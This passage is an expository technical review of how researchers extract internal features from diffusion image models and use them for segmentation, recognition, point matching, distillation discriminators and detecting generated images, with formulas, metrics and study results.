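# Using the Internal Features of Diffusion Models to Judge How Realistic Generated Images Are

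## How a diffusion model turns an image into features

A diffusion model is a program that makes images by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to a large collection of pictures and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at a time, usually guided by a written description (the prompt), until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, works this way. Its weights are open, so researchers can record what happens inside it.

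The network can also process existing pictures. A researcher can add noise to a photograph, pass it through the network once, discard the prediction and keep the intermediate numbers the network computed. These numbers are the photograph's diffusion features. A network that can generate convincing pictures has presumably learned a lot about what pictures look like, so researchers have tried to use its features to judge how realistic an image is. The features may separate photographs from generated images, or they may track quality, so that better-looking images score higher. An experiment can support one of these claims without testing the other.

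### From pixels to a noisy latent

Stable Diffusion uses a design called latent diffusion, which comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The design avoids the computation needed to run a diffusion model on every pixel, since most of the information in a digital image is detail that people cannot see. Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small array, the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model then works only on latents, so it never adds noise to pixels.

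According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder divides an image's height and width by 8 and outputs four channels in place of red, green and blue. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a later version with the same latent format, therefore turns a 512 × 512 image (786,432 numbers) into a 64 × 64 × 4 latent (16,384 numbers), which is 48 times smaller. This compression loses some detail, and the card lists the lossy autoencoder among the model's limitations.

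The rule for adding noise comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They add noise in 1,000 small steps, and a fixed number β_t sets the variance of the noise at step t. Write α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of all the α's up to step t. A sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so nobody has to carry out the steps one by one. For a clean latent z_0, a single formula gives the noisy latent at any step:

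z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an array the same size as the latent, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the weight on the image shrinks and the weight on the noise grows. On the schedule in the model card, the two weights are about 0.87 and 0.50 at step 200, 0.53 and 0.85 at step 500, and 0.07 and nearly 1 at step 1,000.

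The denoiser is the network that receives z_t, the step number t and, in text-to-image models, an encoding of the prompt. Its task is to output ε. Training picks a random image, step and noise sample, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction ε_θ. Anyone who has the prediction can rearrange the noising formula into an estimate of the clean latent, as Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, show:

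ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

At high noise, many different images could have produced the same z_t. The estimate is roughly their average, so it looks blurred, which is why generation takes many steps.

Many newer models use a variant called flow matching. *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the noisy latent as z_t = t·z_0 + (1 − t)·z_1, where z_1 is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the difference z_0 − z_1. Here t = 1 is the clean image, so a "high timestep" can mean a lot of noise in one paper and little or none in another.

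### The extraction recipe

To extract features from Stable Diffusion, *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) follows a procedure that *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used on earlier diffusion models.

1. Encode the image into its latent z_0.
2. Choose a noise level. Linhardt and colleagues state it as a percentage of the total number of steps, so 20% means step 200 of 1,000.
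3. Draw random noise and mix it into z_0 with the formula above.
4. Run the denoiser once on the result, with or without a prompt.
5. Record the output of one of its layers, and discard the predicted noise.
6. Average that output over all positions in the image. A layer with 1,280 channels on a 16 × 16 grid outputs 327,680 numbers, and averaging leaves a vector of 1,280.

The diffusion model stays unchanged. Any training in later experiments is limited to a small model that takes the vector as input. The result still depends heavily on the choices in steps 2, 4, 5 and 6.

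### What the choices change

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net. Its first blocks shrink the latent to a coarse grid (down-sampling), a bottleneck processes it there, and the remaining blocks enlarge it again (up-sampling). Xiang and colleagues tried each combination of layer and noise level on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The best features for recognising the class came from the middle of the up-sampling half, with only a little noise, rather than from the bottleneck, where the representation is most compact. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar result for Stable Diffusion. They used a large collection of human judgements about which of three objects is least like the other two, and checked how often the features picked the same object. Features from the second up-sampling block matched people's choices most often. The agreement was still modest, at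 45.31% for the best layer of version 1.5, where guessing gives about 33% and disagreement between people limits the score to about 67%.

Xiang and colleagues report the highest accuracy that their search found, and the best combination varies by model and dataset. The accuracy of the best layer is a fair estimate only if the researchers chose that layer using different images from the ones they used to measure accuracy.

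The noise level determines how much fine detail survives. *Mind the Gap* (2025) summarises earlier findings that high noise and early layers give features about what the image depicts, while low noise and late layers favour small details. In experiments on spotting defects, *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) got its best results from the same pairing, with step 801 for a coarse up-sampling block, 401 for a finer one and 201 for the finest. For recognising objects, Linhardt and colleagues saw little loss up to about 30% noise and a decline after that, because heavy noise eventually hides the object as well as the texture. This trade-off makes it hard to choose a noise level for judging realism, since a generator's mistakes may be in the texture (skin, hair, the grain of a wall) or in the overall arrangement of a scene. The specific noise sample seems to matter much less than the noise level, as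 Xiang and colleagues saw no obvious difference between random and fixed noise.

A prompt such as "a photo of a dog" helps most when the noise is heavy. Linhardt and colleagues found that naming the object kept the features' agreement with human judgments steady across noise levels, and that automatically generated captions did about as well. At very high noise, however, the denoiser relies almost entirely on the text, so the features reflect the prompt more than the picture. If an experimenter uses different sorts of prompts for photographs and generated images, a classifier could separate the two groups by the wording alone.

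Linhardt and colleagues compared averaging features over all positions with taking the maximum and with no pooling. Averaging beat the maximum and did at least as well as no pooling. But their test concerned whole objects. A six-fingered hand occupies only a few of the hundreds of positions, so averaging over all of them will dilute its effect on the pooled features.

Most newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (DiT), a stack of blocks that all work at the same resolution. Features can be extracted from a DiT in much the same way, though *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds normalization to the list of choices that determine what the features show. DiT features have tended to be weaker than U-Net features, even though DiTs generate better images. Meng and colleagues trace at least part of the gap to long skip connections, which carry information in a U-Net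 directly from the early blocks to the late ones. They trained two DiTs from scratch that differed only in whether they had these connections. On a task of finding matching points in pairs of images (the left ear of two different cats, say), the features of the DiT with skip connections scored 41.10 and those of the other scored 34.68. When they stopped training the DiT with skip connections early, so that the two models generated images of about the same quality, its features still scored 38.85. Their explanation is that a denoiser needs information about the noise in its last layers to predict it, and without skip connections that information has to pass through the middle layers, where it contaminates the features. So a weak result from a DiT's features may be due to its lack of long skip connections.

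### Four things called "latent"

Papers on this subject use "latent representation" for several different objects. The table gives their sizes for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Object | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latent | The encoder's compressed copy of the image, before any noise | 64 × 64 × 4 |
| Denoiser activations (diffusion features) | The output of a layer inside the denoiser at one noise level | One number per channel after averaging |
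| Denoising trajectory | The series of partly denoised latents between noise and image | 64 × 64 × 4 at every step |
| Reconstruction error | The difference between an image and the model's rebuilt copy of it | 512 × 512 × 3, often reduced to one number |

Only the activations come from inside the denoiser. A researcher can compute the autoencoder latent without running the denoiser. One kind of reconstruction error doesn't need the denoiser either, because the image only passes through the encoder and decoder. Another kind involves turning the image fully into noise and regenerating it, so the result also includes the denoiser's errors.

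In *Image Embedding for Denoising Generative Models*, Asperti, Evangelista and colleagues (2023) use "latent" to mean the starting noise from which a diffusion model regenerates a given image. They trained a network to find that noise for photographs of faces, and the regenerated faces differed from the originals by a mean squared error of only about 0.0015. They also found that two diffusion models with the same training data turned the same starting noise into practically identical images. This noise therefore depends more on the training data than on the network, which makes it very different from the activations of a particular layer.

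### Three meanings of "realistic"

Whether an image is a photograph depends on whether a camera or a generator made it, not on how it looks. Detectors of generated images try to determine which one made it, so a perfect detector would give the same verdict on a flawless generated portrait and a botched one.

Whether an image looks like a photograph depends on the people who view it. There is no single human accuracy to compare a detector with, because accuracy varies with the subject, the generator and how the researchers picked the images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised about 80% of real images, but only 58% of generated ones in everyday scenes and 40% in more unusual scenes. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54%, barely above guessing, on pictures chosen to be difficult.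 People did far better in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where they correctly identified 85.7% of real portraits and 84.7% of generated ones. Their accuracy was higher on images from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9%) than on those from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%). *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged some AI faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than actual human faces.

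In the third sense, a set of images is realistic if its statistics match those of a set of photographs. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, point out that this criterion can't be used to judge an individual image, yet people judge images one at a time. A generator that always returned the same good photograph would fail the statistical test badly, even though viewers would find each image realistic.

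An image's probability under a good model of photographs is not a good measure of its realism. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, explains why with the example of a program that simulates tosses of a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. Theis instead counts an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from the distribution in question, and proposes a formal score for this. No algorithm can compute the score in general, because it involves the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No formal definition of realism has won wide acceptance.

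### The measures

A linear probe tests what information a set of features contains. The researcher keeps the features fixed and trains one weight for each number in the feature vector, so that the weighted sum separates two classes or predicts a score. Because the probe is simple, a good result means that the features already contained the information in an easily readable form. It does not show that the diffusion model uses that information when it generates images.

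Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on photographs and the accuracy on generated images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people who viewed everyday scenes scored 80.05% on photographs and 58.29% on generated images, a balanced accuracy of 69.17%. The measure matters most when the classes differ in size. On a test with 900 photographs and 100 generated images, a detector that labels everything a photograph has an ordinary accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

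Both kinds of accuracy depend on a threshold, the score above which a detector classifies an image as generated. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, two detectors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of generated images at the same false-alarm rate. For example, a detector that scores half of the generated images above every photograph and cannot tell the other half from photographs has an AUROC of 0.75. A second detector, whose scores for photographs and generated images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC. If each threshold is set so that only 1% of photographs trigger a false alarm, the first detector catches about 50%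 of the generated images and the second about 9%. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than AUROC for anyone who has to screen mostly genuine photographs.

The usual measure for quality scores is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If people rank four images 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8.

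The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to measure how closely generated images resemble real ones. They pass both sets through Inception, an image classifier that learned from the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection, and record its features. For each set they compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary and move together. Then

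FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3 over the photographs, and 12 with a standard deviation of 2 over the generated images, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Zero is the best possible score.

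Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises steadily as noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls are added to images. But the formula uses only means and covariances, so sets of images that differ in other ways can still get a perfect score. For example, a feature that is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance between them is zero. The score also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for their model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out test images. Researchers can also apply the formula to features other than Inception's, such as autoencoder latents.

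Many detection experiments use the million-image benchmark from *GenImage* (2023), which pairs ImageNet photographs with generated images of the same 1,000 classes. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) lists its eight generators as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong, VQDM, ADM, GLIDE and BigGAN, all of which are diffusion models except BigGAN. Each generator has its own subset, so researchers can train a detector on one and test it on the others. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still runs this cross-generator test, with 50,000 photographs and 50,000 generated images in the test sets. However, GenImage's photographs and generated images also differ in file format and size.

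## What diffusion features have been used for

Much of the work on diffusion features uses them for tasks unrelated to realism, such as outlining objects in photographs, recognising them, and finding the same point in two pictures. These tasks show what information the features contain, and which layers and noise levels reveal it most clearly. The one established use of diffusion features in judging generated images comes from training faster generators.

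### Outlining objects from a few labelled images

Semantic segmentation means giving every pixel in an image a label, such as "hoof", "mane" or "background". Labelling training images by hand is slow, so in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) tried to use only a few dozen labelled images. They started with diffusion models already trained on large unlabelled collections to generate one kind of picture each (horses, cats, bedrooms or faces). These models worked on pixels instead of latents, and the researchers kept a separate feature vector for each pixel instead of averaging over the image.

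They first searched for the most informative layers among the 18 blocks in the up-sampling half of their U-Net. For each block and noise level, they trained a small neural network on 20 labelled images to predict a pixel's label from its features, then tested it on 20 others. They scored the predictions by mean intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted region and the true one divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over all labels. The middle blocks did best at every noise level, and light noise gave better results than heavy noise. The coarse early blocks were better suited to large parts, and the finer late blocks to small ones.

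The final method combines blocks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 at steps 50, 150 and 250, which gives 8,448 numbers per pixel. Ten small networks each predict a label from these numbers, and a vote decides the final one. Baranchuk and colleagues deliberately used the same blocks and steps for every dataset, so the results depend little on a lucky choice of settings.

With 30 labelled photographs of horses and 21 possible labels, the method reached a mean IoU of 65.0%. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, reached 63.4% after training on the same unlabelled pictures. An earlier method based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, reached 45.4%. On bedrooms, the three methods scored 49.4%, 45.0% and 31.3%, respectively. On faces and cats, the lead over the masked autoencoder was smaller than the variation between runs. With only 10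 labelled photographs of horses, the diffusion features still gave 56.9%.

In a side experiment closer to the question of realism, Baranchuk and colleagues trained the label predictors on hand-labelled generated images and tested them on photographs. For cats, the score was 53.7% after training on photographs, 47.9% after training on images from the diffusion model, and 41.1% after training on images from a GAN. For horses, the scores were 65.0%, 62.4% and 60.0%. They suggest that training on generated images gave lower scores because these images are less varied, may lack some kinds of object, and can contain shapes so distorted that people can't decide how to label them. The experiment can't show whether the features also differ in some subtler way between generated images and photographs.

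The method needs a good diffusion model for the right kind of image, which was a serious restriction in 2021. Recent work is less specialised. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) uses a diffusion model to build a general segmentation model without labels, then fine-tunes it on a small labelled set. With 100 labelled images, it reached 93.5% of the mean average recall of a reference model trained on 100,000, and with 5,000 it matched the reference.

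### Recognising objects

Xiang and colleagues trained a linear probe on diffusion features to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a conventional classifier trained directly on the labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, the probe reached 50.0% and the conventional classifier 69.3%. The features contained a lot of information about objects even though they were learned without labels, but a linear probe on them could not match ordinary training on the harder dataset.

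Diffusion models that generate better images tend to have more useful features, but image quality is an unreliable guide. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their basic diffusion model with a larger and better-trained one, the images improved and probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.5% to 95.9%. They also trained a model with only 64 noise levels instead of 1,000. It could not generate meaningful images, yet its probe accuracy was less than 3 points lower. In long training runs, accuracy peaked and began to decline while the generated images were still improving.

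They also found that classifiers did slightly worse on autoencoder latents than on pixels for CIFAR-10 (96.0% against 96.3%) and clearly worse for Tiny-ImageNet (65.3% against 69.3%), probably because the compression discards useful information. This matters for judging realism because details that the encoder discards never reach the denoiser, so they are missing from the features of every layer.

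The diffusion transformer that Xiang and colleagues tested, DiT-XL/2, has 28 blocks and was trained on ImageNet. Its best features for CIFAR-10 came from block 12, and for Tiny-ImageNet from block 13. In *Diff-Feat*, Lan, Zheng and Yin (2025) also found that block 12 of DiT-XL/2 was best for photographs with many labels each (a street scene might have "car", "tree" and "sign"). This held at every noise level they tried, and the middle blocks were also best on other datasets and in transformers of other sizes. Their highest scores come from combining image features with features of the image's captions from a separate language model, so the image features alone score lower.

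One explanation for the middle blocks' advantage involves residual connections. Each block in a standard transformer adds its output to its input, so fine detail from the first blocks travels through all the later ones. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) uses a transformer with an encoder that extracts information from the noisy latent and a decoder that does the denoising. The paper removes the residual connections from the encoder and gives the decoder the detail it needs by passing it the sum of the outputs of all the encoder's blocks.

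Probe accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7.8 points between the encoder's best block and its final output in the standard version of the smaller model, but by only 1.2 points in the new version. The new version also had higher accuracy overall with 12 encoder blocks than the standard one had with 20, and its FID improved from 8.98 to 7.68. This fits Meng and colleagues' findings on long skip connections, since Ji and colleagues' separate route also carries low-level information around the middle blocks.

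Recognition generally works best with light noise. On the scale Ji and colleagues use, where 0 is a clean latent and 1 is pure noise, the best probes used 0.15 for the standard model and 0.05 for the new one. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for classifying plankton with U-Net features. Accuracy was highest around step 25 and dropped sharply when the noise was much heavier.

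### Matching points between images

A harder test is to find matching points in pairs of images, as Meng and colleagues did. *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this using Stable Diffusion 2.1 without further training. The method extracts features from both images with an empty prompt, and keeps a layer's output at every position instead of averaging over the image. It then matches a chosen point in one image to the position in the other whose feature vector has the highest cosine similarity to the chosen point's vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

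Using diffusion features, Tang and colleagues matched 59.5% of points correctly on SPair-71k, a benchmark with 12,234 test pairs in 18 categories. The general-purpose encoder OpenCLIP matched 41.4%. A match counts as correct if its distance from the right point is within 10% of the longer side of the box around the object. For matching two views of the same scene, where small details matter more, accuracy declined as they added noise.

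Their method could also match a duck to a penguin, and a photograph to an oil painting. This is a mixed sign for judging realism, because the method can only match an eye in a photograph to an eye in a painting if the two have similar features. The difference between photograph and painting must therefore have a fairly small effect on the features at that layer and noise level. A trained probe might still find the difference, but a simple comparison of feature vectors could easily miss it.

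The same procedure failed at first on diffusion transformers. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu et al., 2025) applied it to Flux, a large text-to-image transformer, and got only 29.9% of the points right. The paper traced the problem to two of Flux's 3,072 channels, whose average values were about 41 and −32, while the median size of a value was 0.13. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest numbers in a vector, and these two channels are nearly constant across the image, so all positions looked alike.

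Each block already contains a normalization step that rescales every channel by an amount that depends on the noise level and the prompt. When Gan and colleagues took the features after this step, the score rose to 65.3%. Setting the few remaining oversized channels to zero raised it to 67.1%, well above the 57.7% that they list for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Most of the improvement came from the noise level. In a separate comparison, normalization based only on the step number gave 60.9%, while normalization based only on the prompt made the features worse than the raw ones (20.3%). Oversized channels affect a linear probe less, because it can learn a tiny weight for a huge channel, but a researcher who compares raw transformer features directly may wrongly conclude that they contain little information.

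*Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) goes further and turns a newer transformer, FLUX.2 klein, into a matching network. It adds features from another encoder and a new output stage that predicts the matches. The diffusion model is a useful starting point, but the results no longer measure what its original features contain.

The table lists the layers and noise levels these studies chose. Steps run from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise), but the models use different noise schedules, so the same step can correspond to different amounts of noise.

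| Task | Model | Layer | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Pixel U-Net | Up-sampling blocks 5–8 and 12 of 18 | 50, 150, 250 | Baranchuk and colleagues |
| Classification (CIFAR-10) | Pixel U-Net | Up-sampling block 7 of 12 | 11 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Classification (CIFAR-10) | DiT-XL/2 | Block 12 of 28 | 121 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Classification (many labels) | DiT-XL/2 | Block 12 of 28 | 30 | Lan and colleagues |
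| Point matching | PixArt-α | Block 14 of 28 | 141 | Gan and colleagues |
| Point matching | Stable Diffusion 3 | Block 9 of 24 | 340 | Gan and colleagues |
| Point matching | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Block 23 of 38 | 380 | Gan and colleagues |
| Point matching | Flux | Block 28 of 57 | 260 | Gan and colleagues |

Most of the chosen layers are near the middle of the network, or the middle of its up-sampling half. But every row comes from a search for layers that represent objects well, and a search for signs that an image is generated could lead to different layers.

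### Comparing the features with human similarity judgments

Linhardt and colleagues tested whether diffusion features group images the way people do. They used 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people. Unlike segmentation, classification and matching, this task has no correct answer. For the diffusion model, they computed the cosine similarity between the features of each pair of images in a set of three. The image outside the most similar pair was the odd one out.

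Agreement was similar for the best layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (45.31%), Stable Diffusion 2.1 (43.29%), and Stable Diffusion Turbo, a faster version that needs fewer steps (45.47%). These scores are 29% to 36% of the way from guessing (about 33%) to the ceiling (about 67%). Networks trained on ImageNet without labels do about as well, although Stable Diffusion was trained on a far larger collection.

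Earlier studies of smaller diffusion models suggested that the bottleneck holds most of the information about meaning. In Stable Diffusion, the second up-sampling block did better than the bottleneck, though only slightly in version 1.5. Linhardt and colleagues also tried to predict 45 properties of each photographed object from the features. Most were easiest to predict from the second up-sampling block, but the colours red, green and yellow were easier to predict from layers nearer the input and output.

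Linhardt and colleagues also ran the test on the text encoding of each object's name, without any image. These encodings matched human similarity judgments 44.30% of the time for version 1.5 and 48.47% for version 2.1. In version 2.1, the names predicted human judgments better than the diffusion features of the photographs did.

Low agreement does not mean that the relevant information is missing. It may be present in a form that cosine similarity doesn't pick up. To test this, Linhardt and colleagues replaced each feature vector r with Wr + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector that they learned from part of the human data. If people kept images i and j together and rejected k, training increases

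exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

where S_ij is the cosine similarity of the transformed vectors for i and j. A penalty on large entries in W keeps the transformation from distorting the features too much. Agreement improved substantially, and the second up-sampling block stayed ahead. But the transformed features were only slightly better than those of models that had learned from much less data, after similar treatment, and they remained behind models trained to match images with text.

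A high score after a learned transformation is evidence that the information can be extracted from a model, but not that the model originally organised images as people do. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared several networks before and after fitting them to the same odd-one-out data. The original networks arranged the images quite differently from one another, with correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.5. After fitting, their arrangements were much more alike.

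All three versions of Stable Diffusion are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a diffusion transformer. Work by Gan and colleagues suggests that a repeat would need care, because the test depends on cosine similarity and a few oversized channels could distort the score. Newer models might do better with proper normalization. Even a perfect score would not be evidence about realism, because all the images were photographs and people judged which objects belong together.

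### Judging images while training a faster generator

A diffusion model usually runs its denoiser dozens of times to make one image. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to do the job of the original model, the teacher, in one to four steps. Many of the best methods add adversarial training, in which a discriminator learns to tell the student's images from a set of reference images, while the student learns to make images that the discriminator can't tell from the references.

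*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (LADD; Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) builds a discriminator from the teacher's features. As in the usual extraction recipe, the method adds fresh noise to the student's latent and runs the teacher on it. A small trainable network, called a head, is attached to the output of every attention block. The heads also receive the noise level and an encoding of the prompt, and they keep the spatial layout of the features instead of averaging over the image. An earlier version of the method used a general-purpose encoder instead of the teacher, which required decoding every latent into pixels and limited the discriminator to 518 × 518 images.

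The noise level controls what the discriminator responds to. When Sauer and colleagues used mostly low noise, the student's textures and small patches looked realistic but the image as a whole was incoherent. Higher noise improved the overall arrangement, and very high noise reduced fine detail. They chose to set the noise level randomly, by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and mapping it to the range 0 to 1 with a logistic function. Half of the resulting noise levels are above 0.73, where the latent is 27% image and 73% noise.

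That is far more noise than the 0.05 to 0.15 range where Ji and colleagues got their best object recognition, so an experimenter who copied the settings from the recognition studies could miss errors in a scene's layout.

Sauer and colleagues also suggest that generative features may be closer to human perception, citing work in which diffusion models used as classifiers relied more on an object's shape than on its texture, as people do. Linhardt and colleagues start from similar findings, but they measured only modest agreement between people and the intermediate features. These results can both be true because the first describes a whole model's classifications and the second describes the geometry of one layer. Still, the modest agreement weakens the case for treating such a discriminator as a stand-in for a human viewer.

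Sauer and colleagues generated LADD's reference images with the teacher instead of using photographs, because generated images follow their prompts more closely. On a standard automatic measure of how well an image matches its text, photographs from a common captioned collection average 0.29, while Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.35 on the same captions. Students trained against generated references followed prompts substantially better than students trained against real images. The resulting model, SD3-Turbo, matched its teacher's image quality in four steps.

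The discriminator therefore learns to separate the student's quickly generated images from the teacher's slower ones, not photographs from generated images. If the teacher tends to make skin too smooth, the discriminator will favor overly smooth skin, and the student will learn to produce it.

Generated references are now common. *Bringing Adversarial Loss to the Text Stream of Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Chen and Song, 2026) cites six systems that use them, including LADD. The paper's own system, NitroFusion2, uses features from a different part of the network. In many recent transformers, the prompt and the image pass through the blocks together as two sets of tokens (feature vectors for a word fragment or an image patch). The two sets exchange information, so the text vectors come to depend on the image. Chen and Song place most of their discriminator's weight on these text vectors.

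Changing the text the discriminator receives can also direct it to one aspect of an image. An image-captioning model describes each reference image under six headings: typography, object, style, background, action and layout. At each training step the discriminator gets either one of these descriptions or all of them, and a separate set of heads handles each aspect. With the typography description, for example, the text vectors mostly gather information from the part of the image that contains lettering.

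The gains were largest for images made in a single step. On a benchmark for long English text inside images, NitroFusion2 scored 43.3, against 29.2 for a rival one-step method and 11.7 for Z-Image-Turbo, the model it started from. All three scores are far below the 91.7 that Z-Image-Turbo reached with eight steps. On GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, NitroFusion2 scored 75.9 in one step and Z-Image-Turbo 75.0 in eight. In controlled comparisons, discriminators that read the text vectors beat those that read the image vectors on every benchmark. But these benchmarks mainly measure how well images follow the prompt and spell words, so they are weak evidence about which vectors would be better for judging photographic realism.

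NitroFusion2's 100,000 reference images come from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast generator distilled from an earlier model. NitroFusion2's discriminator learns to treat these images as the standard, so there is no reason to expect it to flag Z-Image-Turbo's images as generated.

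## Separating real from generated objects with Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Exploring real–synthetic boundaries in diffusion latent space* (Bonechi, Andreini and Toniella Corradini, 2026) is the most direct test of whether diffusion features can separate real objects from generated ones. Baranchuk, Xiang, Linhardt and their colleagues looked for the denoiser layers that represent objects best, while Bonechi and colleagues looked for the layers that best separate real objects from generated ones.

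The researchers expected a model trained to imitate real images to place real and generated objects in different regions of its feature space. A perfect generator, however, would produce images with exactly the same distribution as photographs, so no features could separate the two groups. If the features do separate them, the cause could be flaws or recurring patterns in the generators' output, other differences between the two collections, such as their subjects or sources, or both. The accuracies in the study are very high, but it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

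### From an image to one vector per object

The main dataset has 4,037 images, of which 1,654 are photographs and 2,383 are generated.

| Source | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1,000 | Photographs, often of busy scenes |
| Pascal VOC | 654 | Photographs, usually with the main object in the centre |
| DALL-E 3 | 709 | ImagiNet, a benchmark for detecting generated images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 566 | GenImage |
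| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 547 | GenImage |
| Midjourney | 561 | GenImage (version 5) |

All four generators date from 2022 or 2023. Bonechi and colleagues kept only images in which a cat, dog, person, car, bird, boat or train fills more than a tenth of the picture. COCO and Pascal VOC come with outlines of the objects in each photograph. The generated images don't, so the researchers made outlines with Mask2Former, a segmentation network trained on COCO, and threw out the ones that looked wrong.

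They then turned each object into a vector:

1. Resize the image to 512 × 512 and encode it into a latent.
2. Run the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at step 0, where there is practically no noise.
3. Record the output of 15 layers, two from the down-sampling half of the U-Net and three from the up-sampling half at each of three grid sizes (64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16).
4. Shrink the object's outline to the layer's grid and keep only the features inside it.
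5. Average those features into one vector.

The study calls the two halves of the U-Net its encoder and decoder. These are parts of the denoiser, separate from the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, so "down-sampling" and "up-sampling" are clearer names.

Averaging over an object dilutes a local flaw less than averaging over the whole image. An object that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 26 of the 256 positions on a 16 × 16 grid, so a malformed hand has roughly ten times as much weight in the object's average as in the image-wide average.

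The procedure comes from two earlier papers by the same group, which tested whether Stable Diffusion represents two dogs as more similar than a dog and a truck. The later paper, *An analysis of pre-trained stable diffusion models through a semantic lens* (Bonechi, Andreini and colleagues, 2025), found that the first 16 × 16 down-sampling layer preserved an object's meaning best, and that adding noise steadily degraded it. The 2026 study describes only step 0, so it leaves open whether heavier noise, which helped Sauer and colleagues' discriminator respond to the overall arrangement of a scene, would reveal other differences between real and generated images.

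### Distances between objects

Bonechi and colleagues first measured how far apart the vectors lie, without training anything. They used distance correlation to compare about 26 million pairs of objects for each layer.

To compute the distance correlation between two objects, we tabulate the gap between every pair of entries in each object's vector, then adjust both tables so that each row and column averages zero. The measure is high if entries that differ widely in one vector also differ widely in the other. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced it in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* and showed that it runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when the two quantities are independent. Two identical vectors score 1.

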